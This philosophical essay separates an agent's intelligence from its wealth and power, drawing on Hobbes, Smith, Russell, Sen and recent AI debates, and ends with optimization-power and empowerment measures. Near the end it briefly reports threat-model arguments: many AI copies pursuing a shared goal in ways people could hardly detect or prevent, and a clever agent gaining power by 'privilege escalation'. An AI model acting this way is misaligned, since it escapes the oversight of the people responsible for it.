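# Intelligence, wealth and power: separating an agent's abilities from its resources

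## The question and the terms it needs

Intelligence, wealth and power are all names for an ability to get what one wants. A skilled negotiator and a rich buyer may each be able to get the same house, the negotiator by finding the right argument and the buyer by paying more. An agent is anything that acts towards a goal, whether a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Separating an agent's abilities from its resources means working out how much of its success comes from the agent itself and how much from the things at its disposal. The usual method treats intelligence as part of the agent and wealth as external to it.

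In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, asks what we predict when we believe that someone is intelligent. He imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he knows where the friend wants to go and trusts the friend to find a way there. One commenter pointed out that "wealth" and "power" also describe an agent's ability to achieve its goals, and asked whether Yudkowsky would distinguish intelligence from them or treat the words as synonyms. The question is fair, because resources can make up for a lack of ability, as when a bad navigator reaches the airport with a police escort.

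Another commenter answered that wealth and intelligence are both kinds of power, and that they differ mainly in that people think of wealth as outside the agent and intelligence as inside it. As a test, the commenter proposed changing the environment while leaving the agent intact, which would change the agent's wealth but not its intelligence. The commenter added that the distinction "might become merely conventional" where it is hard to say exactly where the agent ends, as with someone whose normal thinking depends on a certain food or drug. But the test always depends on where that boundary is drawn, because nobody can leave an agent intact without first deciding what belongs to it.

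### Hobbes, Smith and Russell on power

Writers have listed wealth beside the powers of the mind since at least the seventeenth century. In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness*, the tenth chapter of *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) defined a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good" and divided it into natural and instrumental power. Natural power is the "eminence" of the faculties of body or mind, such as extraordinary strength, good looks, prudence, arts, eloquence, liberality and nobility. A man acquires instrumental powers through his natural powers, or by luck, and uses them to acquire more. Hobbes's examples are riches, reputation, friends and good fortune itself. He compared the growth of this kind of power to a heavy body that gains speed the further it travels.

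Hobbes's division mostly matches the commenter's, but his two lists do not correspond exactly to what is inside and outside a person. He lists nobility as a natural power, yet a few lines later he says it is power only in commonwealths that give nobles privileges. A duke who moves to a country without those privileges loses the power of his title, though his body and mind are unchanged. Eloquence is power because listeners take it for prudence, and the sciences are "small Power" because few people can recognise them. In both cases, the power of a faculty inside a person depends on other people's opinions. The power of riches also depends on their owner's character. Riches bring a generous man friends and servants, but without generosity they only expose him to envy.

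Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, argues that Hobbes changed his view of power between his early works, *The Elements of Law* (1640) and *De Cive* (1642), and *Leviathan*. On her reading, the early works treat only a person's faculties as power in the proper sense. Riches, authority and friends are products and signs of faculties, so riches deserve honour as evidence of the ability that acquired them. When Hobbes argues in those works that people are roughly equal in power, he compares their strength, wit and knowledge, but not their friends or riches. In *Leviathan*, Field argues, an individual's power is a capacity that society constitutes and that may have nothing to do with natural faculties. Many commentators disagree with her and think that riches already counted fully as power in the early works. Either way, the early view as Field describes it is a poor guide to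 ability, because an heir's riches are a sign of someone else's faculties.

In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith repeated Hobbes's claim that wealth is power, but narrowed it. Smith argued that someone who makes or inherits a great fortune does not thereby gain political power, civil or military, though the fortune may provide the means of acquiring both. The fortune directly gives its owner the power of purchasing, a command over the labour, or the produce of labour, "which is then in the market".

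Under that last condition, the power of money depends on what other people have to sell. Smith observed that half an ounce of silver might command more labour at Canton than an ounce did in London, and that in the sixteenth century the mines of America reduced the value of gold and silver in Europe to about a third of its former level. A family that kept the same chest of silver through those years lost about two thirds of its purchasing power. A change of environment can therefore alter an agent's wealth by forcing it to leave goods behind or by changing how much the goods it brings can buy.

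Bertrand Russell (1938) defined power more broadly, as "the production of intended effects", in *The Forms of Power*, the third chapter of his book *Power*. This definition covers generals, millionaires and engineers. He took it to make power a quantity, though one that doesn't always allow two people to be compared. If two people have similar desires, and one achieves everything the other does and something else besides, he has more power. But if two artists both want to paint good pictures and become rich, and one manages only the pictures and the other only the riches, Russell saw no way of estimating which has more power. Rough comparisons are still possible when one person achieves many of his aims and another only a few.

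Elsewhere in the book Russell compared power to energy. He saw wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence on opinion as forms of power, which passes continually from one form to another. He thought that attempts to isolate a single form, especially the economic one, had led to errors of great practical importance. His warning matters for any attempt to divide an agent's success into a share due to intelligence and a share due to wealth, because the agent may already have used its intelligence to make money and spent some of that money on schooling before anyone measures either.

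### The terms

Russell's definition combines two things that need separate names. "Production" is something that happens, but he describes the people he compares by what they "can achieve". Rush, in *Introduction*, a chapter on political power that cites Russell, holds that power has a potential as well as a use, and that failed attempts to exercise it are as much a part of politics as successful ones. The commenter under Yudkowsky's post was also inclined to treat power as the potential to steer events rather than the act of steering them. Here, *power* means an agent's capacity to bring about outcomes it wants, whether or not it uses that capacity, and *influence* means the difference the agent actually makes to its environment. The friend who could drive to the airport but stays in bed has the power to get his passenger there but no influence on whether she arrives. If he does set out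 and his car breaks down in a tunnel, he has a lot of influence on the city's traffic, but not in a way he wanted. And if a train would have brought her to the airport at the same hour, even a faultless drive makes little difference to her arrival.

*Intelligence* is the part of an agent's power that comes from how well it finds and chooses plans. Some writers deny that intelligence is power at all, and people were still debating this in 2026 in the replies to *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. The friend's intelligence shows in the route he picks and in how soon he thinks of another when the first is blocked. Defining intelligence as all the power inside the agent would be simpler, but it would include too much. The LessWrong post *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* illustrates the difficulty using Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, on which intelligence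 measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The post objects that a billion dollars would vastly increase that ability, but people wouldn't call the money intelligence. A commenter replied that having a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world, and that reasoning ability is all an agent brings with it to every environment.

The reply deals with the money but works less well for physical strength and charm. As the post's author answered, these seem to belong to a human being just as much as intelligence does, since all of them are facts about a body. The post proposes looking at what each capacity does. Intelligence helps an agent select, develop and carry out its plans, while wealth and charisma mainly help with carrying them out. On this view, the friend's sharp eyesight and quick reflexes are inside him but are not part of his intelligence.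 That leaves two boundaries to draw, one around the agent and a smaller one around its planning, which nearly coincide for a bare algorithm, since it has no body, but are far apart for a person.

A *resource* is something usable for several goals, where using it for one makes it less available for the others. The petrol that the friend burns on the way to the airport will not take him to the seaside on Sunday. *Wealth* consists of the resources that an agent owns or commands and that could in principle belong to another, such as the petrol, the car and the money for the toll. The friend's alertness is a resource, because he can use it for driving or for reading a difficult book, but it is not wealth, because he cannot give it to a neighbour. Wealth is therefore narrower than Hobbes's instrumental powers, which include reputation as well as riches. Reputation depends on what other people think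 and is in that sense outside its owner, but the owner can hardly sell it to someone else.

The *environment* is everything that does not count as part of the agent: the streets, the weather, the passenger, and the other drivers, including rivals. Field illustrates Hobbes's remarks on competition with two people racing to grab an apple. The faster runner doesn't reduce the slower one's speed but does remove his power to get the apple, which shows how much power, unlike strength or speed, depends on the surroundings.

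The *boundary* assigns each part of a situation to the agent or to its environment. Most people would treat the friend as the agent and his car as part of the environment. Someone planning traffic lights may find it more natural to treat the friend and the car together as the agent, which makes the car's top speed a property of the agent. Some facts are harder to assign. Yudkowsky notes that his prediction of a safe arrival also requires the friend to know the city, and he calls this knowledge a relation between the friend and the city, "hence, a property of both". Drawing a boundary still requires a choice, and the usual one is to assign the memory of the streets to the driver and the streets themselves to the environment, although the memory is useless in another town.

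A *policy* is the rule by which an agent turns what it has observed into actions. One policy is to take the bridge, or the tunnel if the radio reports an accident on the bridge. A policy includes what the friend would have done in traffic that never occurred, so one trip reveals only a small part of it. A *position* is the state of the environment an agent starts from, including the resources it finds there, such as a house ten minutes from the terminal and a full tank. A poor policy in a good position will often beat a good policy in a bad one, so results alone are weak evidence of ability.

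### Why the split matters, and the steps it takes

The most obvious use of separating abilities from resources is to compare minds. In chess, both players start with the same pieces, so a long run of wins is evidence about the players' abilities. In Yudkowsky's account, believing that Garry Kasparov is better than some ordinary grandmaster means putting more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. Few other contests start so evenly, and an observer who reasons the same way about business or war will credit some people with talent when they only started with more resources.

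Separating abilities from resources also helps predict how an agent will do in a new setting, because the forecast depends on what the agent takes with it and what it leaves behind. Hobbes held that a man's worth is what others would give for the use of his power, which depends on their need and judgement. An able general is therefore worth much less in peace than in war, even though his abilities are the same. The distinction also helps in judging what more intelligence or more resources would do. According to the LessWrong post, a well-meaning agent with a counterproductive plan may change the plan if it becomes more intelligent, whereas extra money may only help it carry out the same plan faster. The post acknowledges that this does not hold for agents whose values are bad to begin with.

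Separating abilities from resources also matters for assigning credit. When a firm prospers, its managers will credit their decisions and its investors will credit their capital, and the explanation people accept determines who gets the pay and praise. But finding the source of a success does not settle who deserves the reward. Hobbes held that the person best able to use riches well is the worthiest of them, and may still have no right to them.

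For any particular agent the work falls into seven steps, and most of them rely on the ones before.

1. Fix the sense of "power" in which intelligence counts as a kind of power.
2. Measure how much the agent can bring about.
3. Draw the boundary between the agent and its environment.
4. Settle the cases that the boundary leaves in doubt, among them notebooks, drugs, hired experts and rented computers.
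5. Compare the agent with others at equal resources.
6. Divide the credit for the outcome between intelligence and resources.
7. Move the boundary and see whether the division changes.

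## In what sense intelligence is power

People who call intelligence a kind of power may mean several things. Some mean that intelligence and wealth belong on the same list of advantages. Others mean that a good mind makes a fortune more useful, or that minds produced every fortune. One could also treat a fortune as a store of other people's thinking, or hold that intelligence and wealth play different roles when an agent acts. If the two are items on one list, an observer can add up how much of each an agent has, but if one multiplies the other, the observer learns little from the amount of either alone.

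### Two resources, or a resource and a multiplier

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a just society should share out resources equally, and he counted both personal resources, such as health and talent, and impersonal ones, such as land and money. As *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) recounts, he wanted the distribution of goods to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". People may end up with more because they chose to save or to do more profitable work, but not because they started with more ability. This treats talent and inherited land alike, as unearned advantages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* also groups abilities with holdings of land, as facts that a theory of justice may regard as morally arbitrary. Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Death Spiral* describes intelligence as a card that life deals, and a more unfair one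 than wealth.

Talents are hard to value on the same scale as goods. Dworkin imagined an auction in which people with equal budgets bid for all the available goods. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explains that the value of a share should reflect its opportunity cost, meaning what other people lose by going without it, and an auction price measures that. The shares are equal only if nobody would prefer someone else's. If people could also bid for each other's working hours, many would want a gifted surgeon's time, so she would have to pay a high price for her own free afternoons and could afford them only by operating. Her less talented neighbour would buy his leisure cheaply. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and equal opportunity for welfare*, calls this result the "slavery of the talented". Dworkin rejected it too, and proposed taxes modelled on the insurance that people would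 have bought against lacking marketable talents. So although talents are useful, as goods are, a society cannot trade them like goods without taking away their owners' liberty.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that people with equal goods may be very unequal in what they can do with them. He called the things a person is able to do and be the person's capabilities. Those who follow his approach use the term "conversion factor" for anything that determines how much capability a good provides. A bicycle gives transport to someone who can ride it on a decent road, but not to someone whose legs are paralysed. Arneson makes the same objection to standards based on resources, since handicaps and talents affect how much satisfaction people get from the same goods. On this view, intelligence is a conversion factor because it affects what a person can achieve with the same goods.

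Simple arithmetic shows how this differs from Dworkin's list. If power is the sum of intelligence and wealth (*P* = *I* + *W*), one more unit of intelligence adds one unit of power to anybody. If power is their product (*P* = *I* × *W*), it adds a hundred units to someone with a hundred units of wealth and nothing to someone with none. Economists call two inputs complements when, as in the product, each adds more if there is more of the other.

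The best argument for multiplication is that a mind with no means of acting achieves nothing. A navigator locked in a cell may know the fastest way to the airport, but she can't go there. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) gives the example of a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb only when all three are used together, so it would be odd to ask how much of that capacity belongs to the battery.

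Intelligence and wealth usually raise each other's value, but power is not strictly their product, because a person who lacks one can still have some power. A foolish person with a fortune can eat well and hire a driver, and a clever person with no money can often talk her way into a first job. Sen's conversion factors also include much besides intelligence. For example, a person needs legs and a road to ride a bicycle, however intelligent she is.

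### Which of them produced the other

In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that intelligence is the source of the other powers. He quotes the saying that intelligence is no match for a gun and replies that guns did not grow on trees. Early humans had no claws, armour or venom, and no ready-made steel blades, but their descendants made weapons and aircraft and invented money. Money exists for humans and not for mice or wasps, he writes, "because we go on believing in it". On this view, people who contrast intelligence with wealth or weapons are contrasting it with things it produced.

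This is a strong argument about the human species, but it doesn't carry over to individuals. The LessWrong post *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* separates the two, treating the power of the species as the background against which individuals compete. In one of its examples, Paul Atreides, the hero of *Dune*, gains access to his family's atomic weapons by passing a genetic test. Those weapons are a product of human intelligence, but not of his own. The post calls this "keyholder" power, because the world contains locks that only a particular person can open. A billionaire's bank account works similarly, since it accepts only his password and signature.

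Resources also produce further resources. According to the same post, the growth of an agent's power is, to a first approximation, equal to the power it already has. With a growth rate *k*, this is *dP/dt* = *kP*, the equation for exponential growth. If intelligence affects only the rate, the starting position matters more over a lifetime than a large difference in skill. For example, a clever investor whose fortune grows continuously at 10 percent a year needs about 92 years to catch up with a rival who starts with a hundred times as much money and whose fortune grows at 5 percent. An agent far more intelligent than everyone around it might, according to the post, make sudden jumps, which this equation does not describe.

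The reverse claim is that wealth is outsourced intelligence. Someone who pays a lawyer uses the lawyer's intelligence for an hour, and someone who buys a medicine benefits from the thinking of the chemists who developed it. The post *Three Notions of “Power”* makes the economic argument that in a perfectly efficient market, nobody gains by making a thing instead of earning the money to buy it. Money would then be almost the same as the ability to get whatever one wants.

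The post's counterexample is smallpox. In 1774, the year Louis XV of France died of the disease, an English dairy farmer named Benjamin Jesty deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, a mild disease which he knew protected milkmaids against smallpox. The king could have paid any physician in Europe, but there was no market in immunity, because hardly anyone knew the method and most people couldn't tell it from the many fakes. Buying expertise takes enough judgement to recognise it. Money also buys land, fuel and physical labour, none of which is anybody's intelligence, so the claim is true of at most part of what money does.

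The size of that part may change. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on AI, argues in *Why intelligence isn't a thing* that intelligence is a resource for solving problems, not an entity with a will. His evidence is that developers can copy an AI model, run it on thousands of machines and combine it with others. Customers can buy more of this resource much as they buy electricity. Drexler also distinguishes two meanings of "intelligent", since people call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. Someone who buys expert work gets the work done but may learn nothing from it.

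One commenter on *Three Notions of “Power”* thinks that cheap intelligence would make dominance over other people more important, because insights would always be available but defence, law and taxes would still depend on dominance. If so, as intelligence gets cheaper, less of an agent's power will come from having more intelligence than others.

### Different jobs in carrying out a plan

In *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, Michael Aird proposes that intelligence helps to select plans, while wealth mainly helps to carry them out. He thinks, for instance, that greater knowledge and rationality are much more likely than a billion dollars to lead someone to work on reducing existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival or long-term future), which he regards as a priority. This proposal leaves aside whether the intelligence or the wealth came first.

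One objection is that money affects the choice of plans too. A traveller with £20 takes the bus to the airport and a traveller with £2,000 may charter a helicopter, although both plan equally well. Aird also grants that a rich person can pay for courses or retire early to study. He answers that this money helps with planning only by first increasing intelligence, but his answer doesn't cover the helicopter example, where money changes the choice without increasing intelligence.

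Aird's distinction holds if "helping to select a plan" means helping to choose well from a given set. Let *A*(*w*) be the set of plans that an agent with wealth *w* could carry out, and suppose the agent would rank these plans by how much it values their results. More wealth enlarges the set, so the best plan in it may be better than before, while more intelligence brings the agent's choice closer to the best plan available. The first traveller's set didn't include the helicopter, whereas Louis XV's did include infection with cowpox, and he died because neither he nor his doctors chose it.

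This version also explains why intelligence and wealth are often complements. If the bus is the only plan in the set, good and bad planners both take it, but if the set has a thousand plans, some excellent and some ruinous, the quality of the choice matters much more. This version is simplified, because an agent can use intelligence to acquire wealth and enlarge its later sets, but it gives a definite answer for a given moment. Intelligence is power in the sense that an agent that finds and chooses better plans from the same set can bring about more of what it wants.

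### Powers and their vehicles

It is easy to confuse a power with what underlies it, which the philosopher Anthony Kenny called the power's vehicle. Whisky can make people drunk, and the vehicle of that power is the alcohol in it. A chemist can weigh the alcohol, but the power is a fact about what would happen if someone drank the whisky. The political theorist Peter Morriss applied this distinction to politics and used the term "vehicle fallacy" for the mistake of treating a person's resources as their power.

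A bank balance, which is a bank's record of what it owes a customer, is a vehicle in this sense. The customer's power is what she could get by spending the balance, and that depends on the market, as it did with Smith's silver. Menge generalises this worry in *The role of power in social explanation*. To explain events in many different societies, power would have to be a stable causal capacity that does not depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. Menge argues that access to resources does not provide such a capacity, and that neither the ability to use force nor collective acceptance does either.

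An IQ score records how a person's brain performed on one set of questions on one day. The brain is presumably the vehicle of the person's intelligence, so the score is even further than the brain from being a power. Barack and Jaegle define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks. They argue against identifying it with the brain, because people's brains can differ considerably without their intelligence differing. An artificial neural network may be intelligent too, although it works by another mechanism. If intelligence were the mechanism, each of these differences in mechanism would be a difference in intelligence. A high score also doesn't show what a person can bring about, so the modest relation between IQ and income isn't paradoxical.

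Morriss also distinguished ability from what he called ableness. A poor man who can chew caviar has the ability to eat it, but he lacks the ableness if he can't afford any. Power, as a capacity to bring about outcomes with the resources one has, is ableness. Intelligence is closer to ability, because a person keeps it when circumstances prevent its use. "Intelligence is power" is therefore misleading if it suggests that they are the same kind of capacity. Intelligence contributes to ableness only when circumstances let a person use it.

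The political scientist Keith Dowding thinks Morriss was too quick to call the reduction of power to resources a fallacy. He sees no fallacy if resources are measured relationally, so that the power of a sum of money depends on how much other people have. Resources can then serve as a measure of power, but the measure describes the owner's whole situation, not just the bank balance. In a passage quoted in *Power and Luck*, Dowding also separates power from luck. Someone may get what she wants simply because others want the same thing, so to judge her power one has to ask what would happen if their preferences changed.

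### How intelligence and wealth differ

Intelligence and wealth differ in several ways that matter for separating them.

| | Intelligence | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | A person can teach others but cannot give away the ability to learn | A gift or sale moves it to a new owner |
| Depletion | Use does not consume it, though it takes time and attention | Spending removes it |
| Recognition by others | Necessary only when the plan needs other people's help | Necessary for almost every use of money |
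| Range of environments | Very wide | Wide, but only where people accept the claim |
| Choice of goals | Can show that a lesser goal does not serve a greater one | Mainly makes more goals affordable |

Software is an exception to the first two rows. A developer can give a new owner a copy of an AI model and keep the original, which is impossible with a banknote. Running the copy still uses electricity and computer time. Wealth that comes with keyholder power is harder to transfer than it looks. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* mentions aristocratic manners, which aristocrats learn as children and which help them cooperate with each other. Someone who buys a duke's estate doesn't acquire these manners along with the land.

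A sharper difference between intelligence and money is that money depends more on other people's recognition. Dowding calls the ability to bring about outcomes "outcome power", and the ability to do so by deliberately changing other people's incentives "social power". He traces social power to the resources that people bring to a bargain. Money works almost entirely through social power, since a payment gives someone a reason to act. Jesty's knowledge gave him outcome power directly. The cowpox would have protected his family whatever the neighbours thought, and he used it 20 years before Edward Jenner popularised the method. Intelligence does depend on an audience when it works through persuasion, since even a good lawyer can't persuade a judge who can't hear the argument.

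Even someone who commands other people does not always have a strong bargaining position. *Three Notions of “Power”* describes Zhu Di, who ruled China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys submitted to him and brought gifts, and he often sent them home with gifts worth more than theirs. By contrast, Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had very few people to command but made a great deal of money. Facebook bought the company for a billion dollars when it had 13 employees.

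Aird notes that a billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any country, between 1900 and 2020, but not before about 1700 and probably not after the year 3000. Intelligence in general would help in all those periods, but some parts of it, such as knowing when each American president was born, are useful less often than money. Being useful in a wide range of circumstances is therefore typical of intelligence but cannot define it.

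Wealth is also easier to measure on a single scale than intelligence is. When many traders exchange many goods, prices reduce bargaining power to one number. Abilities are harder to combine in this way, because knowing how to prevent smallpox does not help anyone prove a theorem. *Three Notions of “Power”* suggests that skill at problems nobody yet understands might come close to a general ability. However, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), which defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, argues that no single quantity can represent it without arbitrary choices.

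A more intelligent agent may discover that the career it was pursuing will not make it happy, and drop that goal. Whether it would also revise its wish to be happy is a separate question. Aird takes the agent's values as given and judges plans by how well they fit those values. Money can change what people want over time by changing their habits and the people they spend time with, but it gives them no reason to think an aim is mistaken.

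### The dispute over AI

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for separating intelligence from power. It proposes unpacking intelligence into "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) and defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. Narayanan and Kapoor think the effects of AI depend on power, not intelligence, and they use the distinction to argue that human labour would not become superfluous even in a world with "superintelligent" AI.

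They argue that humans owe their power to tools, including tools that do intellectual work. They therefore think an AI system should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a restatement from September 2025, they describe a long causal chain between improvements in AI and their effects on society. They say the benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI.

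Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of power leaves out what the agent wants. A firm that floods a valley by accident has greatly modified its environment without achieving any aim. Whether the firm meant to do it hardly matters to the people in the valley, so the definition suits a study of AI's effects on society. It suits a comparison of abilities less well, because it counts accidental effects. Distinguishing capability from power also doesn't show how quickly AI might turn one into the other, which is a question of fact. A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to conclude that AI resembles earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually, when the effects may be gradual only at first. The comparison with people who use AI also assumes that those people stay in control of it and do not make its work worse.

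Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, criticized the link between intelligence and power in *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026). He had defined intelligence in conversation as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent; physicists, for example, do not run the world. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because their designers isolated strategic reasoning and rewarded it, whereas political power comes mostly from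 authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate. He argues that training AI systems to write code improves a skill only weakly related to power.

The Stalin example is a good objection to measuring intelligence by what someone can achieve from the position they hold. It doesn't refute a definition that requires success in a wide range of environments, such as Legg and Hutter's, because most of those environments contain no Soviet state to command. Stalin was also a cobbler's son who spent years in exile, so he had to acquire his authority, and that took ability of some kind. But many revolutionaries competed for one position, and winning such a contest is poor evidence that he was the ablest of them. Ranking Stalin against the physicists also assumes that their abilities fall on one scale, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* denies.

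*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* develops the idea that intelligence is a means of acquiring authority. In computer security, privilege escalation is when an intruder with limited access obtains rights that nobody meant to grant. The post distinguishes keyholders, who use privileges they already have, from hackers, who gain new ones by finding flaws. On this account, the powerful need not be the cleverest people at any given moment, but a much cleverer agent could still overtake them. The post leaves open whether any individual has made such a drastic and rapid jump since people began to allocate resources by privilege, and suggests that jumps may become harder as owners secure more of the world's assets. It also suggests that political leaders may underestimate the danger because they know keyholder power so well, and that self-taught outsiders may make the opposite error.

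A commenter on Patel's essay replied that AI need not depend on authority as people do, because thousands of nearly identical copies could act together. Among humans, planning ability, social skill and physical control usually belong to different people, so power goes to whoever can direct the others. An AI system might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense, and its copies could pursue a common goal in ways people would find hard to detect or prevent. If the copies really share a goal, they need much less of the trust that Patel considers essential. However, the commenter also says that the number of copies depends on the available computing power, which is a resource that somebody owns. The commenter therefore shows how intelligence and wealth could work together on a large scale, not that intelligence alone would be enough.

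Patel makes an exception for groups. He cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with national outcomes, which Patel attributes to the benefits able people bring to others. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, yet Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalist competition, and does not expect one AI to outthink the world. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, goes further. He said in a talk covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems.

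Treating groups as agents changes what counts as a resource. A president's authority comes from the millions of people who accept his government as legitimate, and they are part of his environment. If the agent is the state, that acceptance is part of how its members work together, so it is part of the agent.

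## Measuring how much an agent can bring about

To say how much of an agent's power comes from its intelligence, one first has to measure that power. Russell thought the power of people with different aims could be compared only roughly, but researchers who study artificial agents have since proposed exact measures. *Optimization power* scores an outcome by how unlikely one at least as good would have been without the agent. *Empowerment* is how much an agent's actions could affect what it later observes. *POWER* is how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. All three mix the agent's abilities with its circumstances, in different ways.

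### Optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes to score an agent by the size of the target it hits. The calculation needs a set of possible outcomes and the agent's ranking of them. One counts the outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved, divides by the number of all outcomes, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all outcomes)

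Suppose a puzzle has eight possible states and the agent ranks them from best to worst. Only one state in eight is as good as the best, so reaching it scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The second-best state scores 2 bits, the fourth-best 1 bit and the worst 0. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that would have done at least as well. In real cases, that share can be extremely small. Yudkowsky points out that shuffling the letters of a book at random would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

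Counting states this way assumes that they are all equally likely without the agent. When they aren't, we replace the share with the probability that things would have gone at least as well without the agent. If a spring inside the puzzle pushes it into its best state half the time, an agent that gets it there scores 1 bit instead of 3.

The score also includes luck. Someone who guesses the winning number in a lottery with a million possible numbers scores about 20 bits. An agent that picks one of the eight puzzle states at random scores about 1.1 bits on average, because no outcome scores less than zero. One commenter on the post therefore proposed distinguishing the optimization an agent exerts on one occasion from the average it would exert if the occasion were repeated many times. He wrote that he might have had a trillion bits of effect on the world in this life, but only a million in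 a typical rerun of it. Of the two quantities, only the average describes a capacity and therefore measures power.

Yudkowsky treats a high score as strong evidence that some optimizer was at work. That inference requires knowing in advance what the optimizer would want, since any sequence of 30 coin tosses could be somebody's favourite. It also requires knowing how well the optimizer would have done. Another commenter imagined an optimizer that always achieves at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence that it was absent, although chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 times. Similarly, a modest profit is poor evidence that an investor is brilliant, even if most people would have made less.

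Two other examples from the comments are harder for the measure to handle. In one, an AI wants only that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. About half of the possible outcomes satisfy this goal, so the AI can score only about 1 bit. It scores no more if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects a star's energy, to power an endless check that the coin is gone. The AI has had an enormous influence on its surroundings, but the score covers only the one thing the AI cares about. A finer description of the goal would help. Yudkowsky mentions a variant that scores a plan by how improbably high its expected value is among all possible plans. The AI's plan would score higher on this variant, because very few plans make heads as unlikely.

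The other example is a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now steer events much further than Einstein could, so he has more optimization power, but nobody would call him more intelligent. (Whether a password in his memory is part of him is a separate question.) A third commenter described the reverse case, a vastly intelligent AI that has sensors and a power supply but no way to act on the world, and so has no optimization power. Yudkowsky had already said that he did not equate intelligence with optimization power in an arbitrary domain, and his next post divides optimization power by the resources used.

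A high score does not show that the agent did anything difficult either. One commenter compared two tasks, each of which requires an output of 10 million bits. In the first, neighbouring bits must all match, so only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must form a music file of a pleasant song. Many more sequences qualify, so success scores less, though the song is much harder to write. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the rule at once. A searcher that could only try sequences and learn whether each had passed would find the first task harder. This is a fair defence of the score as a measure of results, but the number of attempts, the time and the cost still have no effect on the score, as other commenters complained.

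The eight-state puzzle shows how an agent's position affects its score. Suppose the mechanism jams so that nobody can reach the best four states. A perfect solver then reaches the fifth-best state and scores log₂ (8/5), about 0.68 bits. That is less than the 1.1 bits that random moves average on an unjammed puzzle.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for a measure that doesn't require a goal. They noticed that nearby sugar gives a bacterium more options, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money in the bank does for a person. Players of the board game Othello also do better, on average, when they have more moves available. But counting the available actions isn't enough, because different actions may have the same result, such as turning a page with the left hand or the right.

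They therefore counted distinguishable results, using information theory. Let *A* be a sequence of actions and *S* what the agent's sensors register afterwards. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *S*) is the number of bits that the later observation reveals, on average, about which actions the agent took. Empowerment is the largest value this can have over all ways of choosing the actions:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

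If a robot can reach any of four cells in the time allowed, and can tell which one it is in, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A key that opens a door to four more cells raises this to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the robot's motors fail, its actions make no difference and its empowerment is zero. Empowerment is also lower when an action's effects are unreliable. A switch that always sets a light the way the agent chooses gives 1 bit, but one that does the opposite one time in ten gives about 0.53 bits.

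The third bit in this example comes from a key, which is wealth. But a robot arm strong enough to force the door would have added the same bit, and so would a neighbour who left the door open. Klyubin and colleagues write that an agent can raise its empowerment by going where its actions have clearer effects or by changing its own sensors and actuators. The number does not show which of these happened. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the interface between an embodied agent and its environment. Better senses can also raise empowerment, because control counts only if the agent can perceive its effects. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any result, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see the neuron firing.

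The agent's judgement, on the other hand, does not affect the number. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, explains that the measure depends only on the potential flow of information, so it describes how the agent could affect the world, not what it does. The robot with the key has 3 bits even if it keeps moving into a wall all day. Empowerment is more like power than influence because unused capacity still counts, but unlike power, it does not depend on what the agent wants.

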